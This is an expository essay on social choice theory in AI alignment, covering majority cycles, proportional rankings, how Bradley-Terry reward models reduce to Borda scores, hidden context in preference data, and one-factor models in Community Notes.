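Charles Plott showed in 1967 that, with an odd number of voters, an outcome at one voter's favourite is normally safe from defeat by majority vote only if the other voters can be paired so that the two in each pair want to move it in exactly opposite directions. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that when voters prefer outcomes nearer their own favourites and every outcome can be defeated by another, some series of majority votes leads from any outcome to any other, even one far from everybody's favourite.

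These results give an agenda setter great power in theory, but they assume that users will vote for any improvement, however small. If three users' favourites form a very thin triangle, the middle user's favourite still loses to its projection onto the line between the other two, but those two users might never notice the difference. An almost one-dimensional group can therefore have a compromise that is stable in practice, even without a Condorcet winner.

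### Representing several points on an axis

If a developer can run several models and does not need one behaviour for everybody, an axis becomes useful in another way. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, study how to replace the rankings of *n* users with a smaller number *k*, each of which could guide a separate reward model. They define three kinds of proportional representation:

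- Positional proportionality concerns single options. An option that a given share of users place among their top few must appear that high in a matching share of the *k* rankings.
- Proportionality for solid coalitions concerns groups that agree on which options are the best few. A large enough group must get a matching number of rankings with those options on top.
- Pairwise proportionality concerns comparisons. If at least *t*/*k* of the users prefer one option to another, at least *t* of the *k* rankings must do the same.

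A fast algorithm can satisfy either of the first two kinds of proportionality for any set of rankings. Pairwise proportionality is impossible for some sets of rankings whenever *k* is at least 2 and *n* is at least *k* + 2. On single-peaked profiles, it is always possible together with the other two kinds, using only rankings that are single-peaked on the users' own axis. On single-crossing profiles, it is always possible together with proportionality for solid coalitions, using only rankings that some user holds.

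In a single-crossing profile, the users can be lined up so that those who prefer any one option to another form an unbroken stretch from one end. Cutting the line into *k* equal blocks and taking one user's ranking from each achieves pairwise proportionality. If at least *t*/*k* of the group share a preference between two options, their stretch contains at least *t* whole blocks, so at least *t* of the chosen rankings share that preference.

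In the first profile, with *k* = 5, the blocks contain 20 users each. Taking the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th users gives C-B-F twice, B-C-F once and F-B-C twice. The 40 users who prefer the cautious answer to the balanced one are entitled to two of the five rankings that put it first of the two, and they get two. A developer who chose only the median user's favourite would give everybody the balanced answer.

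The guarantee may matter little in small cases. The basic counterexample has 24 options and four users, whom two rankings must represent. If all the users agree on a comparison, both rankings must respect it, and if exactly half support it, one ranking must. Halpern and colleagues arrange these requirements in loops that no two rankings can satisfy. They searched every case with four users, two rankings and at most seven options, and found no failure. Their method also needs complete rankings, whereas many RLHF datasets contain only a few comparisons from each person.

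### How often the structure is present

These guarantees matter more if single-peaked profiles are common. *Beyond Arrow* measures how common they are among AI benchmarks, where metrics rank language models. The tests covered 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, for a total of 3,486 settings. In 1,426 settings, or 40.9%, the metrics' rankings were single-peaked on every subject.

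Much of this comes from metrics that measure nearly the same thing. When all the metrics measured accuracy, the rankings were single-peaked on every subject in 411 of 415 settings. When at least one metric measured efficiency (running time or output length), this was true in 1,015 of 3,071 settings. The table gives the shares among single-subject profiles with exactly three metrics.

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Consistent majority ranking |
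|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 100.00% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

As the metrics conflict more, single-peakedness disappears much faster than consistent majorities do. Across all settings, majority comparisons gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of the 198,702 profiles, against 66.64% for random rankings of the same size. On OpenML, a different collection of tests, only 4 of 80 datasets met any of three conditions that guarantee consistency, including single-peakedness. Even so, 40 of the 80 gave a consistent ranking, and in another 21 one model beat all the others.

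The percentages do not carry over to users of an assistant, because they come from metrics rather than people and the randomly drawn sets contained only three to five models. The gap between the two columns probably still holds for users, since majority preferences can be consistent even when no single axis fits. A developer who finds that users' preferences are not single-peaked should look for a Condorcet winner before giving up on majority rule. There may well be one, though without the axis a median rule no longer guarantees honest reports.

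### Who loses when views line up

The case so far treats consistent majorities as an advantage, but Miller (1983) argues in *Pluralism and Social Choice* that the preferences that make majority rule consistent also threaten the political system that uses it. He draws on pluralist theory in political science, which attributes the stability of democracies to loyalties that cut across one another, so that people who lose on one question win on another. If all loyalties coincide, the same people lose every time.

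Suppose the majority of users decides whether an assistant states probabilities, whether it keeps answers short and whether it makes jokes, and users split 60% to 40% on each. If their views are perfectly aligned, the same 60% get their way on all three settings and the same 40% never do. If their views are independent, knowing what a user wants on one setting doesn't help predict what they want on the others.

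| Settings on which a user gets their way | Users, if views are aligned | Users, if views are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 21.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 43.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 28.8% |
| 0 | 40% | 6.4% |

In both columns the average user gets their way on 60% of the settings. Miller (1992) proves in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* that this average depends only on the size of the majorities, while inequality between people grows as their views become more aligned. With ten settings, 40% of users still lose on every setting if views are aligned, compared with about one in ten thousand if views are independent.

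Perfectly aligned views are one-dimensional because a user's answer to any question predicts their other answers. A developer who finds that one axis predicts users' views on dozens of settings has therefore found users who are reliably in the majority and, quite possibly, others who are reliably in the minority.

Miller's 1992 paper gives precise conditions for when an axis creates losers on a single question. It defines a permanent loser as someone on the losing side of every majority comparison between two options, and a permanent winner as someone always on the winning side. If a group contains either, its majority preferences have no cycle, because the majority ranking matches the permanent winner's or exactly reverses the permanent loser's. But majorities can be consistent without a permanent loser. A permanent loser's last choice is the majority's first, and on a single-peaked profile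 last choices lie only at the ends of the axis. So a permanent loser can exist only if the median user's favourite is at one end.

In the first profile, the median favourite is the balanced answer, which is the middle option, and every user wins at least one comparison. The 40 cautious users win both comparisons involving the frank answer, and the 35 frank users win when the balanced answer beats the cautious one. The three settings in the table have no middle option, so an aligned minority loses all of them outright. Offering an intermediate version of each would soften the losses, but the same users would still be furthest from the result each time.

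### Cycles as a second chance

Miller went further in 1983 and suggested that cycles help keep a democracy stable, even though social choice theorists regard the unstable outcomes they produce as a defect. If today's winning programme can always lose to another, today's losers have a reason to keep taking part.

Cycles can give minorities who lost a chance to win later. Suppose three users choose an assistant's default style and length. Ana wants frank, short answers. Ben wants cautious, short ones and cares mainly about caution. Cleo wants frank, long ones and cares mainly about length. In separate votes, frank beats cautious and short beats long, each by two to one. But if someone proposes cautious, long answers, Ben and Cleo both prefer them to frank, short ones, because each wins on the issue they care about more. The economist Anthony Downs called such an alliance a coalition of minorities.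 Frank, long answers then beat cautious, long ones, and frank, short answers beat frank, long ones, which completes the cycle.

Miller's later analysis shows that these alliances need particular conditions. If two settings each split users 60 to 40 and views are aligned, 60% of users are in the majority on both, and no coalition can outvote them. If views are independent, 36% are in the majority on both, 16% are in the minority on both, and 48% are in the majority on only one. The package of minority positions then wins only if about 71% of this last group care more about the setting on which they are outnumbered. If they divide evenly, the package gets 40% of the vote and fails.

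Cycles are easiest to produce when people in the majority on one setting tend to be in the minority on the other. In the extreme case, where nobody is in the minority on both, the required share falls to 62.5%. Cross-cutting views therefore allow cycles but don't make them likely.

Mackie (2006), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory*, rejects the idea that cycles are good for democracy. He argues that if majority rule could really produce any policy, any minority might win, but the same would be true if officials chose policies at random. The results could be far from what most people want, and the resentment would outweigh the comfort of having another chance.

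Miller had anticipated the worry and argued that voters who think ahead would keep the results within a small central region, even if cycles continue inside it. Mackie replies that this gives up the benefit of cycles, because if the results stay near the centre, almost no minority ever goes from losing to winning on the same issue. He adds that cycles are rare among large electorates anyway, and that Miller's expectation of many cycles rests on a model in which every ranking is equally likely, which makes cycles as likely as possible. The claim that this model makes cycles as likely as possible is too strong, because a cycle would be almost certain in a large sample from a population divided like the second profile.

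Mackie's dilemma is a persuasive argument against cycles as a remedy for permanent losers, and it is more persuasive for an AI system than for a legislature. A party that loses an election can campaign for the next one. If an assistant's default style changed with every new coalition, outvoted users would sometimes get the style they prefer, but the assistant would be unpredictable for all users.

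He is less convincing when he argues that the membership of the majority can change without cycles. He imagines five voters placed like the five dots on a die, where the central voter can form a majority with any two of the other four. All six of these possible majorities choose the central voter's favourite, so a user in one corner gets the same outcome whether or not they belong to the winning coalition.

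None of this affects the numbers for the three settings, which involve no cycles. Mackie himself accepts the older pluralist view that people are better off when they win on some issues and lose on others. The remaining part of Miller's objection is that a median rule can be fair on each question and still place the same users far from the result on every one. A developer who judges each default separately will not notice this. Detecting it requires following individual users across many decisions and counting how often each is outvoted.

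## The single score in learned reward models

A median rule requires each user's position, whereas the usual reward model pools everyone's comparisons into one score per response. A developer who relies on that score assumes that each person's values fit on a single scale, so that any two answers have a definite order for that person. The developer also assumes that one scale can represent everyone who supplied comparisons. The first assumption can hold even if the second fails, since a cautious user and a frank user may each have a clear scale but order the same answers differently.

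### What a single scale requires of one person

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences a single number can represent. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply their theorem to a common idea in reinforcement learning, that every goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms, about outcomes and lotteries between outcomes:

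- Completeness: for any two outcomes, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent. Indifference counts as a judgement, but having no view does not.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B still does so when a lottery gives each of them the same chance of being replaced by C.

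If a person's preferences meet all four conditions, we can assign each outcome a number so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the theorem gives no way to compare one person's five with another's.

Ranking a fixed list of answers requires only completeness and transitivity. The other two axioms matter because a language model's answers are partly random, and training raises their average score. Continuity requires a user who ranks the medical answers F-B-C to consider some random mix of frank and cautious answers exactly as good as always getting a balanced one. A user who would not accept even a tiny chance of a dangerously wrong answer for any gain in style violates this axiom.

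Goals that include a limit can also violate independence. Suppose a developer wants as much frankness as possible while average alarm stays at or below 5. Answer A has frankness 4 and alarm 4, and answer B has frankness 8 and alarm 7, so the developer prefers A. Now suppose the assistant gives a bland third answer, with frankness 0 and alarm 1, half the time. Mixed with that answer, A averages 2 for frankness and 2.5 for alarm, while B averages 4 for both. The mixture with B now meets the limit and is franker, so the developer's preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example that constrained goals can violate continuity as well. One reward can't fully express such a goal, however much data the developer collects.

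### Values that resist comparison

Philosophers dispute completeness more than any other axiom. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that two options can be good in such different ways that neither is better, yet they are not equal. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy while facing a severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They call such cases preferential gaps and cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

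*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes the standard test for distinguishing a gap in preferences from a tie. Suppose a seriously ill patient can't choose between advice that favours living longer (A) and advice that favours comfort (B). Someone then improves A slightly, perhaps by explaining the treatment more clearly. If A and B had been equal, the improvement would tip the choice to A, so if the patient still can't choose, the two options were not equal.

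A single score can't represent incomparability between answers. If annotators have to pick one answer each time, they might split evenly between A and B, and also between B and an improved version of A, while mostly preferring the improved A to the original. The fitted scores then place B midway between the two versions of A, which implies a preference for the improved A over B that the annotators as a group didn't show. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more generally that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals that rule out incomparability.

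Bowling and colleagues give defenders of scalar reward a partial answer by distinguishing the goals people express from how they pursue them. Under this distinction, inconsistent choices do not show that people's goals break the axioms. This helps answer findings about human error, but a careful patient with a preferential gap is not making an error. Some philosophers hold that every hard choice is hard only because information is missing, though Wang calls that a minority position.

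The practical reply is better, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues supply part of it. A full list of someone's comparisons would take up enormous space and offer little guidance in a new situation, whereas a utility function is compact, and they accept it as an approximation. An assistant also has to give some answer, but it can set out both treatments fairly without resolving the patient's dilemma. The patient may clearly prefer that to a recommendation of either treatment, and a reward model can then rank the fair answer first without comparing a longer life with a more comfortable one.

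This reply works less well when a system acts instead of talking. Wang's example is a self-driving car, whose planner typically adds up safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use with weights that engineers set through test scenarios. The car has to take some path, and nobody claims that the weights are an ethical judgement about who should bear which risk. For most chat answers, one number per person is a serviceable approximation, but the second assumption causes problems much sooner.

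### From comparisons to a Borda ranking

The Bradley-Terry model turns scores into probabilities. If response X has score *r*(X), the chance that a person prefers X to Y is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(X) − *r*(Y)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. To fit the scores, a developer minimises a loss, which for each comparison adds

log(1 + e^−(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)))

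The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one, and grows steadily as the rejected response's score rises above the chosen one's. If everyone shares one scale and their choices differ only by the kind of noise the loss assumes, the fit recovers that scale given enough data. When people's underlying preferences differ, training still produces scores, but they don't represent a shared scale.

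Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof of what they mean. Assume that the developer knows what share of people prefer each response to each other one, and that every response can take any score. Write *p*(X, Y) for the share who prefer X to Y, and σ(*d*) for the probability that the formula gives to a lead of *d*. For one pair, the average loss is

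−*p*(X, Y) log σ(*d*) − (1 − *p*(X, Y)) log(1 − σ(*d*)), where *d* = *r*(X) − *r*(Y)

Raising *r*(X) slightly changes this at the rate σ(*d*) − *p*(X, Y), which is the predicted share minus the actual share. At the minimum, these differences must cancel out across everything X faces, so

average of *p*(X, Y) over Y = average of σ(*r*(X) − *r*(Y)) over Y

The left side is the Borda score of X, the share of comparisons it wins against randomly drawn alternatives. The right side is an increasing function of *r*(X), and the function is the same for every response as long as a response drawn against itself counts as a tie. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

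Ernst Zermelo found the equation in 1929 when working out how to score tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the ranking result for RLHF with annotators who disagree. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the result also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

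### What the fit does to a cycle

Scores can't reproduce the cycle in the second profile of medical answers, because score differences around a loop always add up to zero:

[*r*(C) − *r*(B)] + [*r*(B) − *r*(F)] + [*r*(F) − *r*(C)] = 0

All three brackets would have to be positive to match the majorities. The hundred users make 300 choices across the three pairs, of which C wins 101, B wins 100 and F wins 99. The fitted scores are nearly equal, so the model predicts that each pair splits within one percentage point of even, when the actual majorities are about two to one. It also ranks C above F, although 66 of the 100 users prefer F.

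Later training can magnify a tiny gap in scores. The usual setup multiplies the language model's probability of giving a response by e^(constant × score), where a larger constant pushes the model harder towards high scores. With a constant of 100, the gap of about 0.027 between C and F makes C about 14 times as likely relative to F as it was before. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which nothing holds the language model near its starting point. If slightly more than half of evaluators prefer one of two answers, the model then gives that answer every time. Some methods keep the pairwise results and choose at random among the answers in a cycle, instead of breaking the cycle with a score.

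### A majority winner in second place

A single score can also depart from the majority when there is no cycle and one axis fits everyone perfectly. Suppose three answers, L, M and R, run from short to long, and 51 of 100 users rank them L-M-R while the other 49 rank them M-R-L. These preferences are single-peaked on length. L is the median choice because both middle users favour it, and it is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others by 51 to 49.

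Counting individual choices gives a different order. L wins 51 choices against each rival, for a total of 102. M wins 49 against L and all 100 against R, for a total of 149. R wins 49, all against L. By the Borda theorem, the reward model ranks M first. With L fixed at zero, the fitted scores are about 0.71 for M and −0.80 for R.

| Comparison | Share of users | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
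| L preferred to M | 51% | 33% |
| L preferred to R | 51% | 69% |
| M preferred to R | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are far off. One score per answer can't represent both L's narrow win over M and the fact that M beats R by much more than L does. If L scored higher than M, the model would have to predict that L does better against R, but L gets 51 votes against R and M gets 100. More data would not help, because the table already uses the exact shares.

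There is a decent case for M, since nobody ranks it last and 49 users rank L last. Suppose each L supporter loses one unit of satisfaction when the assistant switches from L to M. Total satisfaction still rises if each of the other 49 users gains more than about 1.04 units. Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over a narrower majority. They also mention the classic complaint that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

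Rankings alone can't distinguish a good compromise from a bland one. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three equally common types of user and three lengths of summary. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium averages 1, yet if choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, medium wins just over half of its comparisons against each of the others and ranks first. It wins because the third type slightly prefers it, although no type values it above 1.

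M's victory also depends on R, an answer that all hundred users consider worse than M. Without R, L wins by 51 to 49. If L and M are equally common among the candidate answers, M comes first only when R makes up more than 2% of them. A defender of the Borda rule could reply that including R is informative, because 49 users prefer even R to L, which may mean they dislike L strongly. But that evidence shouldn't count for more because R appears more often in the dataset.

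Real survey answers show a similar sensitivity. Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center question asking 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favoured each option. The third option had the highest Borda score, although every group ranked it second or third. Averaging the estimated rewards put "not at all likely" first. Moderately changing how often each option appeared as an alternative was enough to produce a different Borda winner. The estimated rewards depend on a model of how people choose, so their average does not directly measure what respondents wanted.

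A developer could reasonably choose M to protect the 49 users from their last choice. But the standard fit would rank M first without any evidence of how strongly those users feel, which makes the result more an override of the majority than a considered compromise. Users could also change the result by coordinating to misreport their preferences. If 48 of the 51 L supporters claimed to rank M last, L would have 102 wins against 101 for M, and the reward model would put L first.

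The result can also reverse if the data is prepared differently. Halpern, Micha and colleagues report that many prominent projects replace the labels for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. The model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. L wins both of its contests, so it ranks first. A step that an engineer added to remove noise may therefore determine whether users get L or M.

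### Hidden context

The reward model is fitted using only the text of a prompt and its responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything else that affects people's choices hidden context. They imagine a company whose assistant helps high school students apply to college, and which asks customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so RLHF trains the assistant to mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but low-income students lose information they need to afford college.

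Suppose that 80% of customers have high incomes and each gains 1 unit from the other content, while each of the remaining 20% gains 10 units from reading about the grant. The grant information is worth 2 units on average and the other content 0.8, but 80% of customers prefer the other content. Simple comparisons don't record how much each customer gains. If customers had given numerical ratings instead, fitting them by least squares would have recovered the averages, although a unit may not mean the same to two people.

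Hidden context can arise even when every annotator has the same tastes. Anthropic published a dataset in which raters judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When a developer combines the two sets, the instruction each rater was following becomes hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models on the combined data that estimate a range of possible scores for each response instead of one value. The range was wide where the two aims conflicted, so the disagreement could be detected without anyone labelling it. Many jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. Marking down responses with a wide range of scores greatly reduced how often the preference model favoured the jailbroken answer.

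### Near-duplicate answers

Language models tend to phrase the same answer in many ways, so a dataset can contain a dozen versions of one reply and a single version of another. This affects a Borda ranking because each extra version is another opponent for every other answer. In the second profile, adding a paraphrase can change which answer ranks first even though no user's preferences change. A paraphrase of the balanced answer B puts C first, since most users prefer C to B and those wins now count twice. A paraphrase of F puts B first, and a paraphrase of C puts F first.

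In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose that when someone adds a response very similar to an existing one, the two should receive nearly the same reward, and the rewards of the existing responses should barely change. They prove that the standard fit doesn't meet this requirement. They instead weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to it than to any other candidate. A dozen paraphrases together then get roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone.

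The remedy works if users value similar responses similarly, so it depends on how the developer measures similarity. Two answers may differ by one word, such as "not", and give opposite advice. If the measure treats them as near-duplicates, the weighting will blur a difference that users care about.

### Overruling everyone

If every user prefers X to Y, a Borda ranking must give X the higher score, because each user ranks X above Y and everything that Y beats. Real reward models can lose this guarantee. They compute scores from shared parameters so that they can score responses that nobody has compared, and as a result, changing one response's score also changes others.

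*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest such model, in which a reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a broad class of loss functions that includes the Bradley-Terry loss, the paper constructs cases in which every user prefers one response to another but the fitted model ranks them the other way round. The fitted model can also fail to reproduce the majority's ranking, even when that ranking is consistent and a weighted sum could express it. Replacing the labels with majority choices doesn't fix the first problem, because every linear rule that uses only majority preferences contradicts a unanimous preference in some cases. The paper also presents a different rule that avoids both failures, but it doesn't work by minimising a loss in the usual way.

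*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows with an example how the failure happens. With numbers chosen for convenience, one user weights the first of two features at 0.5 and the second at 1.

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The user prefers Z to Y. Suppose the squares of the model's two weights must add up to one. Two of the three comparisons involve X, which differs from the others mainly in the first feature, so the model can reduce its loss most by putting nearly all its weight on that feature. Y scores higher than Z there, so the model wrongly ranks Y above Z. Without the limit, it could fit all three comparisons. Disagreements among several users have much the same effect as the limit, because large weights add a large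 loss whenever some users choose the opposite way.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible models, where the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. Their counterexamples use more candidate responses as the model grows. The one for polynomials of degree *d* uses *d*(*d* + 1) + 2, or 8 for degree two and 112 for degree ten. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee of unanimity, but it does not show that large reward models often rank responses against a preference that all users share.

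One condition restores unanimity for weighted sums. It requires, among other assumptions, that the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Real datasets won't meet this condition, but a developer could move towards it by choosing or reweighting comparisons. Even under this condition, the reward model may fail to follow a consistent majority.

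The result can matter in practice even though thousands of annotators rarely agree completely, because it also applies to written principles. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter. If a developer trains a reward model on comparisons that judge helpfulness and toxicity separately, a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could still receive the higher reward, which would be an error however the two principles are traded off.

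### One comparison from each person

Suppose 100 people each compare a frank answer with a cautious one, and 50 choose each. They may all be indifferent and have picked at random, or half may badly want frankness and the other half badly want caution. The data and the fitted scores are the same in both cases. A developer could ship either answer without upsetting anyone if people are indifferent, but if they are divided, either choice leaves 50 people with an answer they strongly dislike.

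Asking the same people the question twice would help separate indifference from firm views. If indifferent people pick at random each time, about a quarter choose frankness twice, a quarter choose caution twice and half choose one of each. People with firm views give the same answer both times. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), by Ge, Halpern and others, extends this idea to people whose preferences are weights on several features. One comparison per person is enough to find the average weights, but not how much people vary around them. Two comparisons per person are enough to find the whole distribution, and so is one if people respond only when they have a strong preference. A developer might therefore learn more by adding a "no strong view" button than by collecting another thousand forced choices.

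In that model everyone's weights have the same overall size, so nobody can care more than anybody else. If intensities differ, no method that sees only anonymous comparisons can reliably recover even the average reward of each answer. Shirali and colleagues prove this by construction. Take any population and make every user's feelings ten times as strong, then add nine completely indifferent people for each user. The average reward of every answer stays the same, but nine tenths of the comparisons now come from people who choose at random. With a larger multiplier and correspondingly more indifferent people, the data come as close as you like to a fifty-fifty split on every pair, whatever the average rewards were.

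Developers can partly correct for disagreement among users if they know which comparisons came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of comparisons from the same user to estimate how much people disagree, and adjust DPO accordingly. This requires only an arbitrary label that links each person's answers, not their name. A company that discards those labels when it pools its data loses information that it can't recover by collecting more comparisons without them.

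### When one score is harmless

A single score works well when people want much the same thing and their judgements differ mainly through carelessness or chance. Halpern, Micha and colleagues note that RLHF has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. Nearly all users of a medical assistant want correct doses and readable paragraphs, so averaging their judgements on these points removes errors without overruling anyone.

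A single score can also be harmless when people disagree. Suppose that whenever a majority prefers X to Y, X also does at least as well as Y against every other candidate. X then has the higher Borda score no matter how often each candidate appears, so an unrestricted fit reproduces the majority ranking. The first profile of medical answers meets this condition. B beats C by 60 to 40 and gets 65 votes against F, while C gets 53, and the other pairs follow the same pattern. In total, B has 125 wins, C has 93 and F has 82. The fitted model predicts all three shares to within one percentage point, and adding paraphrases of any of the three answers would not change the order. L and M fail the condition because L beats M but does much worse than M against R.

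A developer who collects several judgements on each pair can check for such failures by comparing the model's predicted shares with the actual ones. The gap between 33% and 51% for L against M would be obvious. The check can't distinguish an indifferent group from an evenly divided one, because the model correctly predicts 50% for both. To tell them apart, the developer has to know which answers came from the same people.

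## What a one-axis model leaves out: evidence from Community Notes

A developer who knows which answers came from the same person can fit a latent factor model with one axis of disagreement. The model leaves out anything else users disagree about, which can include nearly everything a small group cares about.

### How a fit drops an axis

Consider 100 users who rate an assistant's answers on two grounds. The first is frankness, on which 50 users hold position +1 and 50 hold −1. The second is whether a screen reader, a program that reads text aloud to blind users, can handle the answer's layout. Ten users, five from each side of the first axis, need this and hold position 3. Layout makes no difference to the other 90, who hold position 0. Each rating is

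(first position × frankness of the answer) + (second position × accessibility of the answer)

This calculation assumes that frankness and accessibility are uncorrelated across the answers, average zero and have equal spread, and that the model has no intercepts. Each axis then adds variation to the ratings in proportion to the sum of the users' squared positions on it. That sum is 100 × 1² = 100 for the first axis and 10 × 3² = 90 for the second. Users' positions on the two axes are also uncorrelated, so a one-factor least-squares fit exactly reproduces the axis with the larger sum and omits the other.

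The one-axis model fits 90 users' ratings perfectly. For the other ten, the second axis accounts for nine tenths of the variation in their ratings (9 parts out of 1 + 9), and the model predicts none of that share. It places these users at +1 and −1 like everyone else, so their fitted positions don't show that they need anything different.

With 12 such users, six from each side, the weights are 100 and 108, and the fit drops the first axis instead. The model then predicts that the other 88 users have no preferences. If a developer refits the model every month, two new users could change what the axis means for everyone.

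In both cases one factor explains only a little over half of the variation, so the developer would at least notice a poor fit. But most rating systems give everyone the same short scale, on which nobody can express a feeling three times as strong as anyone else's. If we shrink the ten users' ratings until they vary only as much as other people's, the weights become 91 and 9. One factor then explains 91% of the overall variation, which looks like an excellent fit, but only a tenth of the variation in the ten users' ratings. The second axis would need 56 such users, instead of 12, to displace the first.

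Giving each answer an intercept recovers a little of the lost axis. In the original example, the average position on the second axis is 0.3, so each answer's intercept includes 0.3 times its accessibility. The model then predicts that all 100 users mildly prefer accessible answers, when ten need them and 90 don't care.

### How Community Notes decides what to show

Community Notes uses a one-factor model with intercepts, and X releases the ratings, so outsiders can check what the single factor misses. Contributors write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context. Other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X promises on its help page to show a note publicly if enough contributors from different points of view rate it helpful. Selecting content that gets good ratings from people who usually disagree is called bridging.

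The system does not ask contributors about their politics. It infers who usually disagrees with whom by fitting the rank-one formula, with a baseline added, to the ratings:

predicted rating = baseline + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

The rater intercept measures how generous a rater is. The product of the two factors is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of the axis and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept measures how helpful people find the note after accounting for rater generosity and viewpoint. X publishes a note if its intercept is high enough.

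Training minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large intercepts and factors. The penalty is five times as heavy on intercepts, so ratings are explained by viewpoint where possible. Suppose the baseline is 0.5, the raters' factors are +1 and −1, and the penalties are too small to matter.

| Note | Rating from raters at +1 | Rating from raters at −1 | Note intercept | Note factor |
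|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides approve | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One side approves | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

If 80 of the 100 people who rate the second note are at +1, its average rating is 0.8. Its intercept is still zero because the factors account for every rating. A simple majority vote would publish this note, but X's rule would not.

As Andreou and Sirivianos describe it, X's full system also fits separate models for some topics and groups of contributors, filters out unreliable raters, and rejects notes whose factor is 0.5 or more in either direction. Each model still represents a viewpoint with a single number. According to its documentation, X does this "to avoid overfitting" (mistaking chance patterns in the data for real ones) and expects to add dimensions as the data grow.

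Meta has a similar system, which it describes in the Oversight Board's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025). Meta looks for helpful ratings from contributors who have disagreed about other notes, and also considers whether those contributors probably differ on similar topics. Two people who agree about taxes but not about vaccines could then count as opponents on a vaccine note.

### The held-out test

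Andreou and Sirivianos refitted X's basic model with a second factor, using public data from June 2026. After they removed notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, the fit covered 212.9 million ratings from 1.07 million people on 2.33 million notes.

To find out how many factors the data support, they hid 2% of the ratings, fitted models with zero to three factors to the rest, and measured how well each model predicted the hidden ratings. By then X had replaced the June data with a smaller release, so the complete comparison uses 55.7 million ratings from July. The errors below are root mean squared errors on the scale from 0 to 1.

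| | No factors | One factor | Two factors | Three factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on hidden ratings | 0.3771 | 0.3085 | 0.2899 | 0.2892 |
| Improvement from the last factor | | 0.0687 | 0.0185 | 0.0008 |

The second factor helps about a quarter as much as the first, and the third adds almost nothing. When the researchers repeated the test with five other random selections of hidden ratings, the second factor's improvement was always between 0.015 and 0.030. Before X withdrew the June data, they had also compared the first three models on it, and the second factor cut the error from 0.2936 to 0.2784.

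A separate team, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), obtained a similar result in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* while trying to give more influence to raters who are good at recognising helpful notes. They used 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election and hid a fifth of them. Adding a second factor to X's standard model reduced the mean squared error from 0.082 to 0.071, a fall of 13%. Squaring the errors in the table gives a fall of 12%.

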